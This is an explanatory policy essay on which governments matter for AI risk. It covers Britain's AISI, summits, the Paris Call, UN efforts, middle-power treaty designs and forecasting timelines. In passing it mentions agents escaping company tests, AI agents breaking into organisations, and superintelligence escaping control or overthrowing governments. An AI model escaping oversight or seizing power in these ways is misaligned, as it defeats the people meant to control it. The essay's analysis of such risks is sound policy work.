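Britain's AISI has many testers but no powers, so it could help the European AI Office, which has strong powers but few testers. An AISI finding about a model on sale in Europe could give the AI Office a reason to demand documents or run its own test. This would make both bodies more influential, provided that AISI could share the finding without losing the developer's trust.

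The institutes have cooperated since 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they removed "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator.

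The network has run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in several languages, so that members can compare methods. It cannot bind developers or governments. Its most useful product may be common tools, because countries that measure dangerous capabilities in the same way will find it harder to dismiss one another's results. Several other institutes, including one in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

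*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) favors networks like this over a single world regulator and compares them to the internet, where information can take another path if one connection fails. The comparison works for research, since Japan can continue a study if Canada stops, but less well for access to models. Most of the institutes depend on the same few American companies, so one decision in Washington could cut off all of them except CAISI.

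### What hosting a summit achieved

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed.

| Summit | What participants declared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Testing institutes in Britain and the United States, and an international scientific report |
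| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks | More companies published plans, and the institutes formed their network |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries supported inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign | Large investments in France, and no clear change in safety practice |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI | No clear change in safety practice |

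Of the AI summits, Bletchley has the best record, though by then Britain had already spent several months funding the team that became AISI. The summit gave developers a public occasion to promise access to their models, and it led to the report that Bengio now chairs, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence. Both the promises and the report still exist three years later.

The Seoul promises are easier to check because companies were supposed to publish their plans before the Paris summit. By March 2025, twenty companies had made the promises, up from the original sixteen, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve with published plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plans before Seoul, so the summit could have influenced at most nine. California and the EU later legally required some developers to have such plans, which was probably easier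 because companies already had experience with them.

There was no penalty for breaking the promises. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing enough information about the model's safety. Google denied the accusation, and the politicians had no legal way to pursue it.

France wanted to attract investment, so it moved the subject of the Paris summit from safety to opportunity. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the French government had begun planning this before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. A host can therefore put catastrophic risk in front of dozens of governments for a few days, but the next host can remove it. Bletchley's effects lasted because Britain used the summit to create organisations with staff and budgets.

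### The Paris Call and the United Nations

France returned to the subject of AI safety in November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

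The Call is weaker than the Seoul promises because Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed only the latter. The Call also sets no deadlines, so nobody will be able to count how many signatories have kept it. The alerts could still be valuable, because a method that lets an agent escape from one company's tests may work at another. If a company warned its competitors about such a method, that would be the first evidence that the Call had had an effect.

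Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the work.

The UN has a scientific panel on AI with 40 members and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members. Chatham House gives two reasons to expect little from a binding framework. The United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who want access to confidential models. The UN also seeks consensus, which tends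 to produce uncontroversial texts.

Guterres's call is so far only a declaration. The UN's advantage is that almost every country belongs to it, including many that could one day host large data centres. That would help enforce an agreement once the United States and China had made one, but it does little to get them to negotiate.

### Whether governments have retreated from safety

Kraus argued in August 2025 that liberal democracies were abandoning AI safety. That year's G7 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its American counterpart had also dropped "Safety". The European Commission had withdrawn a proposed law on liability for AI. Kraus mainly blamed the Trump administration, but also blamed competition with China, lobbying and the growing evidence that AI was profitable.

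AISI's change of name is weak evidence that Britain is retreating from AI safety. The institute dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech in 2025 but continued to study biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, which matter more for catastrophic risk. Britain's failure to pass an AI law is better evidence of a retreat, and so is the shift away from safety at the AI summits.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone instead described political interest as cyclical. She expected it to rise again, perhaps after an AI incident, and recommended having policies ready for that moment. Events in 2026 fit this pattern well. After AI agents broke into real organisations, the White House agreed a safety plan with developers, Britain gave its institute more money and France organised the Paris Call. But nearly all of this is voluntary, and governments could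 lose interest again if a year passed without another serious incident.

Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 is the next opportunity to turn the interest into something lasting. Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts could work inside the companies.

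The G20 is a better place for this than the Paris Call because both the United States and China are members, though either could block an agreement. Most of the four principles are easy to support in general terms, so the harder negotiation will be over independent checks. If the Compact guaranteed foreign testers access to models before release, Washington could not repeat its September 2026 request without breaking the Compact.

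## Coalitions of middle powers

The United States or China could block the Manchester Compact, so some researchers want middle powers to act together without waiting for either. Brookings argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but a group of them could keep some control over the technology. A country with no influence over any frontier developer may therefore matter as part of a coalition.

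How much a country adds to a coalition depends on who else has joined. Suppose three countries each supply 30 percent of a chemical that chip factories need, and the factories can manage with half their usual supply. The factories can keep running if one country stops exporting, but if a second country stops too, they lose 60 percent of their supply and have to close. After that, the third country adds little by joining.

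The second country to join is pivotal, meaning its entry gives the group a power it lacked. Once all three have joined, none is pivotal, because any two could still close the factories if the third left.

### A treaty without the superpowers

In late 2025, Conjecture and ControlAI published a plan for middle powers to prevent the development of superintelligence without initial cooperation from the United States or China. They argue that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence and can't stop one alone. Most would end up allying with a superpower and hoping that it still respected their sovereignty after it won. Such an alliance would not protect them from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

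Members of the proposed treaty would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat a project as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

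All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so the target could not easily single one out for retaliation. A country could avoid the penalties by joining a system that verifies that nobody is building superintelligence.

The treaty would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and population. Until then, a government could sign without giving up much or provoking anyone. After that, the team expects the coalition to grow because countries would lose more by staying outside. Eventually the United States or China might join to harm the other, which would then be isolated as the last holdout.

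### Who would take the treaty over its threshold

The IMF estimates 2026 world GDP at about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, so the signatories would need a combined GDP of $25.6 trillion. They would also need a combined population of 1.61 billion. The population figures below are mostly CIA estimates that PRIA Technologies republishes.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Passes both tests? |
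|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17.8% | 5.6% | No |
| G7 without the United States | 17.8% | 5.5% | No |
| EU, United Kingdom, Japan and Canada | 26.5% | 8.5% | No |
| EU and India | 21.0% | 23.2% | Yes |
| G7 without the United States, plus India | 21.0% | 23.1% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7.1% | 2.7% | No |

The EU alone is $2.8 trillion short on GDP, a gap that Japan or the United Kingdom could fill. Population is a bigger problem, since World Bank figures from Trading Economics' *European Union* and *World* also put the EU at less than 6 percent of the world's people. Even with the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, the EU would still be more than 900 million people short.

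Adding India would take the EU past both the GDP and population thresholds. India's economy is smaller than Japan's but still large enough, and it has 1.42 billion people. Without India or China, the EU would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh to join, and the group would then pass the population threshold by only about 20 million people, which is well within the error of the estimates. China could replace India, but the United States would probably see a treaty between Europe and China as an alliance against it.

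Some European countries would be pivotal too. The EU and India together exceed the GDP threshold by only $1.3 trillion. If EU members could leave individually, losing any one of Germany, France, Italy, Spain or the Netherlands would take the group below the threshold, but losing Poland would not. If Japan joined, the group could lose any one country and still pass the GDP test. Only India would then be pivotal, because without it the group would have too few people. However, EU sanctions require the agreement of all 27 governments, so even Malta could block the later penalties.

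How GDP is measured also matters. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP at $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. The EU's share falls to about 14 percent on this measure, but India's rises enough for the two together to pass the threshold. At market exchange rates, a 10 percent fall in European currencies against the dollar would put the EU and India below it.

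Existing coalitions are much smaller. The six countries behind November's Paris Call appear to be Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, based on the list in Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Together they have 6.6 percent of the world's GDP and 1.7 percent of its population. They agreed to very little. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins by praising responsible AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress, which is much weaker than threatening an embargo.

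In September, a larger group went further when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their call is better evidence of interest in a coalition, but a government gives up almost nothing by calling for tests that American companies would have to undergo.

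The threshold is also a poor measure of power over AI developers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan fail both tests by a wide margin, yet together they could halt most production of advanced AI chips. The EU and India pass, but most of their power over chips comes from the Netherlands. Taiwan might not be able to sign, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The treaty would need India or several other populous countries to take effect, but it would achieve little unless the chip-making states also joined.

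### Three other designs

Other researchers would build the coalition around different countries.

| Design | What the group would do | Countries it could not do without |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Ban large training runs and monitor chips | United States and China, then Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| Forethought's plan | Trade support for access to American AI and influence over it | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |
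| Oxford-hosted blueprint | Build frontier models together | Countries with money and data centres, mainly in the EU |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, starts with the United States and China, which Conjecture and ControlAI leave until last. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models of a size that companies had already trained by early 2025.

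To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips, move them into registered data centres and check what they were being used for. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

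The agreement would not need every country to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step in making advanced chips. Countries outside it could not replace worn-out chips or rent the coalition's chips for a banned project. This argument is convincing for countries that have few chips. Countries that already have many would have to join, so the Gulf states could become pivotal if they finish the huge data centres they have planned.

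Most other middle powers would not be pivotal in MIRI's coalition, but one of them might help to create it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for funding proposals, suggests that middle powers could help verify an agreement as neutral parties. If the US and China each refused to admit the other's inspectors but would accept Singapore's, Singapore would be pivotal even if it made no chips.

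Forethought proposes that allies help the United States stay ahead of China. They would build data centres for American companies, buy shares in them, use their models and support American foreign policy. In return, they would demand that allied companies get frontier models on the same terms as American ones, and that allied armed forces get comparable access. If the United States refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

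Only countries with something to withhold can make that threat, so the chip-making states are essential. Britain can offer diplomatic and military support, but it has less to withhold that the United States could not replace. Britain might do more as an organiser, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges it to help middle powers cooperate.

Forethought mainly aims to stop middle powers from losing everything to whoever builds superintelligence first. The allies could also use their influence to demand a pause, which would reduce catastrophic risk more directly. But Forethought acknowledges that a world with more strong states may be more prone to war and dangerous races. Helping the United States move faster could also leave less time for safety.

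A group could also try to build its own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries pool their compute, researchers and data, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have moved to American companies, so it shows whom the project could try to recruit.

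Compute is a larger obstacle. In October 2025, known AI clusters in the G7 countries outside the United States had a capacity of 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues expected the EU to build five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would make the EU the most important member. But they acknowledged that American companies sell much of the hardware, so the project would also need the United States.

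If the project succeeded, its members would have direct influence over a frontier developer for the first time. They could make it publish its safety tests or stop a dangerous training run. But they would also have created another competitor, and a government that had spent tens of billions of dollars to catch up might be reluctant to slow down. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract researchers and push other developers to behave better. That is possible, but companies that pay more and have more compute would still appeal strongly to researchers.

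### Retaliation

Even if members imposed penalties together, the United States could retaliate against them one at a time. In August 2025 it raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, including a 25-point penalty for buying Russian oil. India kept buying the oil for months, so such pressure doesn't always work quickly. But the treaty could require India to cut off most trade with the United States, which would be far more costly than losing some exports to tariffs. European members would also have to worry about their defence, and ASML about its supply of American parts.

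MIRI's agreement largely avoids this problem because the countries best able to retaliate would be running it. The difficulty is getting them to agree, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. The idea has other supporters. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that calls for a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with superintelligence arriving over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

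The early steps of Forethought's plan are unlikely to provoke anyone, since the United States has little reason to punish countries for building data centres and buying American AI. But it would probably treat a threat to sell chipmaking machines to China as a betrayal, because it has spent years keeping these machines out of China.

Forethought's late-stage idea is more extreme. The allies would demand a means of destroying American data centres, which they could use if the United States cut off their access to AI. This would give Washington a stronger reason to keep its promise, but it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing.

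A joint AI project would be less threatening, and Nvidia would welcome the orders. But the United States could refuse to license the chips, limit their number or attach conditions. Such restrictions would become more likely as the project approached the frontier, because American officials would start to see it as a competitor.

### Defection

A simple calculation shows why members might leave the treaty. Suppose that a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion and that staying in the treaty costs it $50 billion, including whatever the United States offers it to leave. Staying is worthwhile only if its membership reduces the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.5 percentage points:

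$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5 percent

A country that isn't pivotal can leave without changing the chance much, so it saves $50 billion at little risk. A pivotal country has more reason to stay, but the United States also has more reason to offer it a good deal. If only the EU and India were in the treaty, the United States would need to win over just one of them. Adding members makes it harder to break up the coalition this way, but gives each member less reason to bear the cost.

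Leicht objects that the treaty would require governments to sacrifice their own interests for a global mission. He argues that middle-power leaders often see their past attempts to export values as a damaging mistake. The plan has no stage at which a government could back out without doing itself much harm. He also expects Americans to take offence at a movement that tries to regulate their economy without asking American voters.

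The obvious reply is that preventing extinction is in a country's national interest because its own citizens would die. Leicht answers that even if this is true, nobody has got very far in persuading governments of it.

The Conjecture and ControlAI team has replied to a similar criticism, that the United States could pressure members one by one until some defected. The team conceded that the first version did not address this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. It added that the treaty would need leaders who deeply believed in the danger. The United States would have little to offer leaders who thought that even the best outcome of the race was an American superintelligence effectively taking over their state.

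This reply is right about what would hold the treaty together, but the belief would have to survive elections in many countries, including victories by parties that had opposed the treaty. Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments more hesitant to join, particularly those that doubted their successors would stay committed. Leicht's objection is therefore strong against the treaty as a plan for the next few years, but it would be much weaker if a major accident convinced several governments that their survival was at stake.

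MIRI proposes stricter rules for leaving an agreement. A departing state would have 12 months to help make its large AI clusters unusable for dangerous work, and the remaining members could still act against it afterwards. These rules might restrain Brazil or the UAE, but they would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, each of which would stay mostly for fear that the other would start racing again. Small countries might avoid joining because monitoring is expensive, so MIRI wants richer members to pay more.

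Washington could easily split Forethought's coalition by separately offering each ally something it wants. If South Korea got guaranteed access to frontier models, it would have little reason to risk its chip exports for Japan's sake. Collective bargaining could prevent this. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* proposes that allies pool their chokepoints before attempting anything as expensive as building their own model. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in June 2026, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. But the United States is a G7 member, so the group is a poor place to plan how to pressure Washington.

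Closer integration could also weaken the allies' threat to leave. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects similarly to a related proposal by Leicht, warning that Europe would become more captive to American developers by tying its industry to their models. Forethought reasons that American companies would lose more money by cutting off a large customer. Both effects are real, but a hospital system that runs on an American model probably needs the developer more than the developer needs it.

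Members of a joint AI project would have the least reason to defect, because leaving could mean losing access to models they had paid for. One departure would also do less damage, since the remaining countries could continue with a smaller budget. The project would be more likely to suffer from arguments over who pays and which country gets the data centres.

### Time

Treaties are slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the precedents for the trade restrictions that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, entered into force more than four years after governments began signing it. Their treaty might need to work faster, because a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses to get there first.

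The team agrees that this is a danger, which is partly why it included a right of self-defence. It hopes economic penalties would slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to develop a credible military threat. This threat is the most dangerous part of the proposal, because an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war with a nuclear power. Unless the coalition formed early, it might have to choose between giving up and risking a catastrophic war.

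Delay would also hurt MIRI's agreement, since better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips, which are easier to hide. The agreement could partly adapt, because its technical body could lower the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the council objected. Two governments could also start an agreement faster than dozens could, if both wanted one.

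Forethought expects the allies' influence to shrink as the United States pulls ahead economically and militarily, so it wants them to start bargaining now. Some of their demands would be fairly modest at this stage, such as transparency about how the American government's AI systems are supposed to behave.

Delaying a joint AI project mainly raises its cost. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A project that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep paying for new models, experiments and chips. Leicht estimates that an allied project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, and expects that total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

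European countries have agreed to try something similar on a much smaller scale. The European Future AI Lab, a joint venture with private companies, should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about 1 percent of what Leicht thinks a competitive project would need each year. The money could pay for useful safety research, but Europe would need far more to get a frontier developer.

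## How the order changes with timelines and the kind of risk

The importance of many countries depends on how soon very capable AI arrives, how many developers are near the frontier by then, and what is most likely to go wrong. For example, the European Future AI Lab should open in 2027. It could help Europe become a third centre of frontier development if AI takes until 2040 to surpass the best human experts, but it will hardly have had time to hire its staff if that happens next year.

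### How soon AI surpasses the best experts

Forecasts differ by more than a decade. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines its milestone as an AI that can match or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The group expects another milestone to come first, an AI researcher so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the group's forecasters now think this AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, probably mostly because of help from AI.

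The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel he sees a one in three chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless something slows development down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

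Others expect longer timelines. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on the podcast in late November (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Lambert predicts that models will become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years, but he doubts that this will make them dramatically different, because someone still has to come up with good research ideas (Lambert (2026), *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*).

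Governments that already have usable powers matter more if timelines are short. The US export directive stopped Anthropic's models on the day it arrived, whereas Illinois's audits begin in 2028. A treaty signed in 2027 would take effect in 2031 if it took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Short timelines therefore increase the importance of the United States, and of its executive branch relative to Congress. They also increase Taiwan's importance relative to the Netherlands, whose chokepoint takes longer to have an effect.

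The forecasts for 2027 and Christiano's estimate assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A government that can impose a slowdown can therefore lengthen the timeline, which is another reason the United States and China matter more if the timeline would otherwise be short.

Long timelines give EU rules time to spread, India and the Gulf states time to build data centres, and China time to replace American chips. Export controls would then be much less effective, and the countries that enforce them would matter much less.

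The disagreement between forecasters probably matters more for third place than for first. Suppose a funder scores influence out of 10 and thinks Britain is more useful in the short run, because its institute already tests models, and the EU more useful later. The scores below are invented.

| | Score if experts surpassed before 2029 | Score if later | Average with Erdil's 20% | Average with a 50% chance |
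|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| EU | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

On these scores, the United States ranks first whatever the chance of AI surpassing experts before 2029. The EU ranks above Britain if that chance is less than one in three, and below it otherwise.

### The EU in a slow and a fast takeoff

Mathias Kirk Bonde, writing as MathiasKB (2022), published *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* while the AI Act was still a proposal. He checked whether the legal scholar Anu Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect would hold in two imagined futures. In the slow one, private companies improve AI step by step. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race for gains that go mostly to the winner.

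| Condition | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| The EU wants to regulate AI | Met | Met |
| Its market is too valuable to give up | Met | Not met |
| Its institutions are able to regulate | Met | Not met |
| Companies and customers cannot escape by moving | Met | Not met |
| One version for the whole world is cheaper than two | Met | Met |

The market condition fails because the value of winning the AI race outgrows European sales. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion to a developer, and obeying an EU rule would reduce its chance of winning by one percentage point. Obeying would then cost it $10 billion on average. A developer that earns $3 billion a year in Europe would do better to leave the European market unless it expected the race to last more than about three years.

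Bonde acknowledged that he had combined a fast takeoff with a government-led race to keep the scenarios simple, and that one does not imply the other. In 2026, progress is fast, but private companies still lead, and they need paying customers to fund the next data centre. The European market may therefore continue to influence them until quite late in a race.

His doubts about the EU's institutions also need updating. He expected member states to block regulation that conflicted with their national interests. They may still block new laws, but the Commission has had the power to enforce the existing rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

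The last condition now looks weaker than Bonde thought, even in a slow takeoff, because developers can vary filters and release dates by country. A fast takeoff would also make unreleased models more important, and the EU's power over those is already disputed. His conclusion that the EU matters less in a fast takeoff still seems right, although the EU is in a better position than he could have known.

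### How many developers are near the frontier

Suppose six developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5 percent

If five of the six are American and the US government makes those five perfectly safe, the chance falls to 5 percent. If only three are American, it falls to 14.3 percent. The US government matters less as development spreads, and each new host country matters more. (In reality the leader is probably more dangerous than the sixth-best company, and a crowded race would make all of them less careful.)

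*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes eight futures, four with a single developer and four with several. With a single developer, either the United States or a rival can gain a large advantage. With several, the result may be joint governance by a group of countries, or instability if groups outside any government become much more powerful. Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for the size of their effects rather than their probability, and focused mostly on American power, so the report is a better guide to who gains influence than to how dangerous each future would be.

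If one American company were far ahead, other countries would matter mainly through what they could persuade the US government to do. Forethought points out that the world would then have a single point of failure, since a breakdown of the American political system would affect everyone.

China would still matter in that case, because it could steal American AI technology or attack to end the American lead. Christiano told Patel that American companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If China stole a superintelligence halfway through its development, the Americans could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which comes from the same circle as the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty plan, warns of a pre-emptive strike by a country that sees it is about to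 lose permanently.

If American and Chinese developers stay within months of each other, as they are now, neither government can make frontier AI safe on its own. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about timelines, but according to Patel they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

With more time, other countries could join them. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five trajectories for AI. In "Plateau", progress slows, Europe narrows the gap and open-weight models spread. In "Big AI", the cost of training keeps newcomers out and a few companies dominate. Europe's regulatory and diplomatic experience is most valuable in "Diplomacy", where an accident or strong evidence of danger pushes governments to negotiate.

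A deliberate attempt to catch up would also make particular countries matter more. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an allied frontier project would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and American coding agents to help build the first model. He would ideally include Britain, Japan and South Korea, but expects them to prefer their existing relationships with Washington, so the project would probably have to start with Canada, willing European countries, Australia and New Zealand. It would take four years, so even if it began in January 2027, it would run to the end of 2030, which is too late if the shorter forecasts are right.

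Leicht sees little use in a cheaper project that stays a few months behind and publishes its model weights. It would give every terrorist and hostile government the latest dangerous capability about four months after the Americans had it. A country that hosted such a project would matter more for catastrophic risk because it would be adding to that risk.

### Which danger is most likely

If the main danger is loss of control, the countries that matter are those that can change how developers train, test and use their models. The United States and China are well ahead on this measure. Britain and the EU follow because they can examine models and ask developers difficult questions.

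Many more countries matter for misuse, especially once people can download the models. How far the harm spreads depends on the kind of attack. A cyberattack on a power grid does most of its damage in the country that runs the grid, so protecting German power stations helps Germany a lot and the rest of the world a little. An engineered disease can start in any country with a suitable laboratory and reach all the others, so the country with the weakest safeguards matters to everyone, as do the companies that make synthetic DNA to order, wherever they are.

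China matters more for both kinds of attack because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The United States does too, because its open models are only a few months behind.

A war over AI would involve a different set of countries. Taiwan is the most obvious flashpoint, and nuclear-armed states such as India, Pakistan, Britain and France matter more here than you would expect from their AI industries. Leicht fears that AI could reignite old conflicts, which may also be far from the countries leading AI development. Forethought wants nuclear-armed middle powers to keep forces that could survive a first strike, because these would give them bargaining power. But it concedes that having more strong states could make biological attacks harder to prevent.

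### Leicht's programme for middle powers

Leicht is best known in this debate for criticising foreign attempts to regulate American AI, but he also proposes that safety advocates in middle powers help their own governments cope with AI that other countries build.

He would start with misuse. If American officials become worried about it, they may try to regulate the models. European officials have much less power over the models, so he expects the same worry to lead them to fund defensive technology, which other countries can then use. European governments are already spending more on their armed forces, which gives such projects a source of money. CFG reached a similar view after its evaluators compared more than forty policies across the five trajectories. They considered AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure one of the six most urgent, but they were judging what would strengthen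 Europe rather than what would most reduce the risk to the world.

The second part is economic. The United States can tax its AI companies and share the proceeds with people who lose their jobs. A middle power cannot do this as easily when its workers' income goes to companies in California. Leicht thinks the world could live with growth rates that differ by 3 percentage points but not by 10. These gaps compound. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 2 percent a year, the other will be about a third larger after a decade of 5 percent growth, or two and a half times as large after a decade of 12 percent growth.

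His main remedy is to trade compute for access to models, as in Forethought's plan. A country would offer a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one or two years, preferably to an AI company rather than the US government. The company would then have a reason to lobby against any later attempt by Washington to cut the country off. The country would still face the dilemma that Abecassis and colleagues describe, in which a country that adopts American AI can be harmed by restrictions on it and one that refuses falls behind.

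The programme's third part is national strategy. Leicht thinks a government with a poor strategy could become dangerous. A chip-making state that AI had badly hurt might try to stop AI development by cutting off supplies, even though this would wreck its own economy. He would help governments think clearly about AI even if that made them less interested in safety regulation, and many safety advocates will disagree with him on this.

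The economic part also needs time. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, so one started today would open in the second half of 2028. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he had expected at least another year to set up these deals.

The obvious objection is that the programme abandons the main risk, since a good industrial policy will not protect Canada if a superintelligence escapes human control. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* made this argument before Leicht's essay. Allying with a superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", succeeds only if the ally wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then respects its partner's sovereignty. If those steps had chances of 60, 80, 90 and 80 percent, the wager would succeed about 35 percent of the time.

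Leicht can answer that none of this gives Canada any power over the outcome. The dispute therefore depends on very small probabilities. If a campaign in a middle power reduced the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 820,000 lives on average, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. A biosecurity programme that reduced the chance of a pandemic killing 100 million people by one percentage point would save a million. Nobody can estimate the campaign's effect well enough to choose between the two, and anyone who also counts future generations will give extinction far more weight.

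This objection is weakest against biosecurity work, which addresses a catastrophe directly and does not depend on the US government. It is strongest against compute-for-access deals, which may make a country richer and calmer but also give frontier developers more compute.

### Low- and middle-income countries

Leicht's advice assumes a government that has the staff and money to carry out a national strategy. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, agrees with much of it but says that Nigeria first has to gain access to the discussions where other countries are making the rules. In Oladimeji's experience, Nigerian officials find talk of existential risk abstract and Western, but respond at once to the worry that profits from Nigerian work and data will end up in San Francisco.

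Oladimeji also sees no need to choose between national interest and global safety. An official who understands misuse and weak oversight can protect Nigerians better and will have more to contribute at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where some of the negotiations take place.

That is plausible for misuse but much less so for loss of control. Nigeria has no frontier developer and no chokepoint, and the telecommunication union cannot stop a training run. It is drafting fairly demanding duties for AI providers, but few of its more than 200 million people can pay much for AI, so a developer that disliked the rules could leave without losing much revenue.

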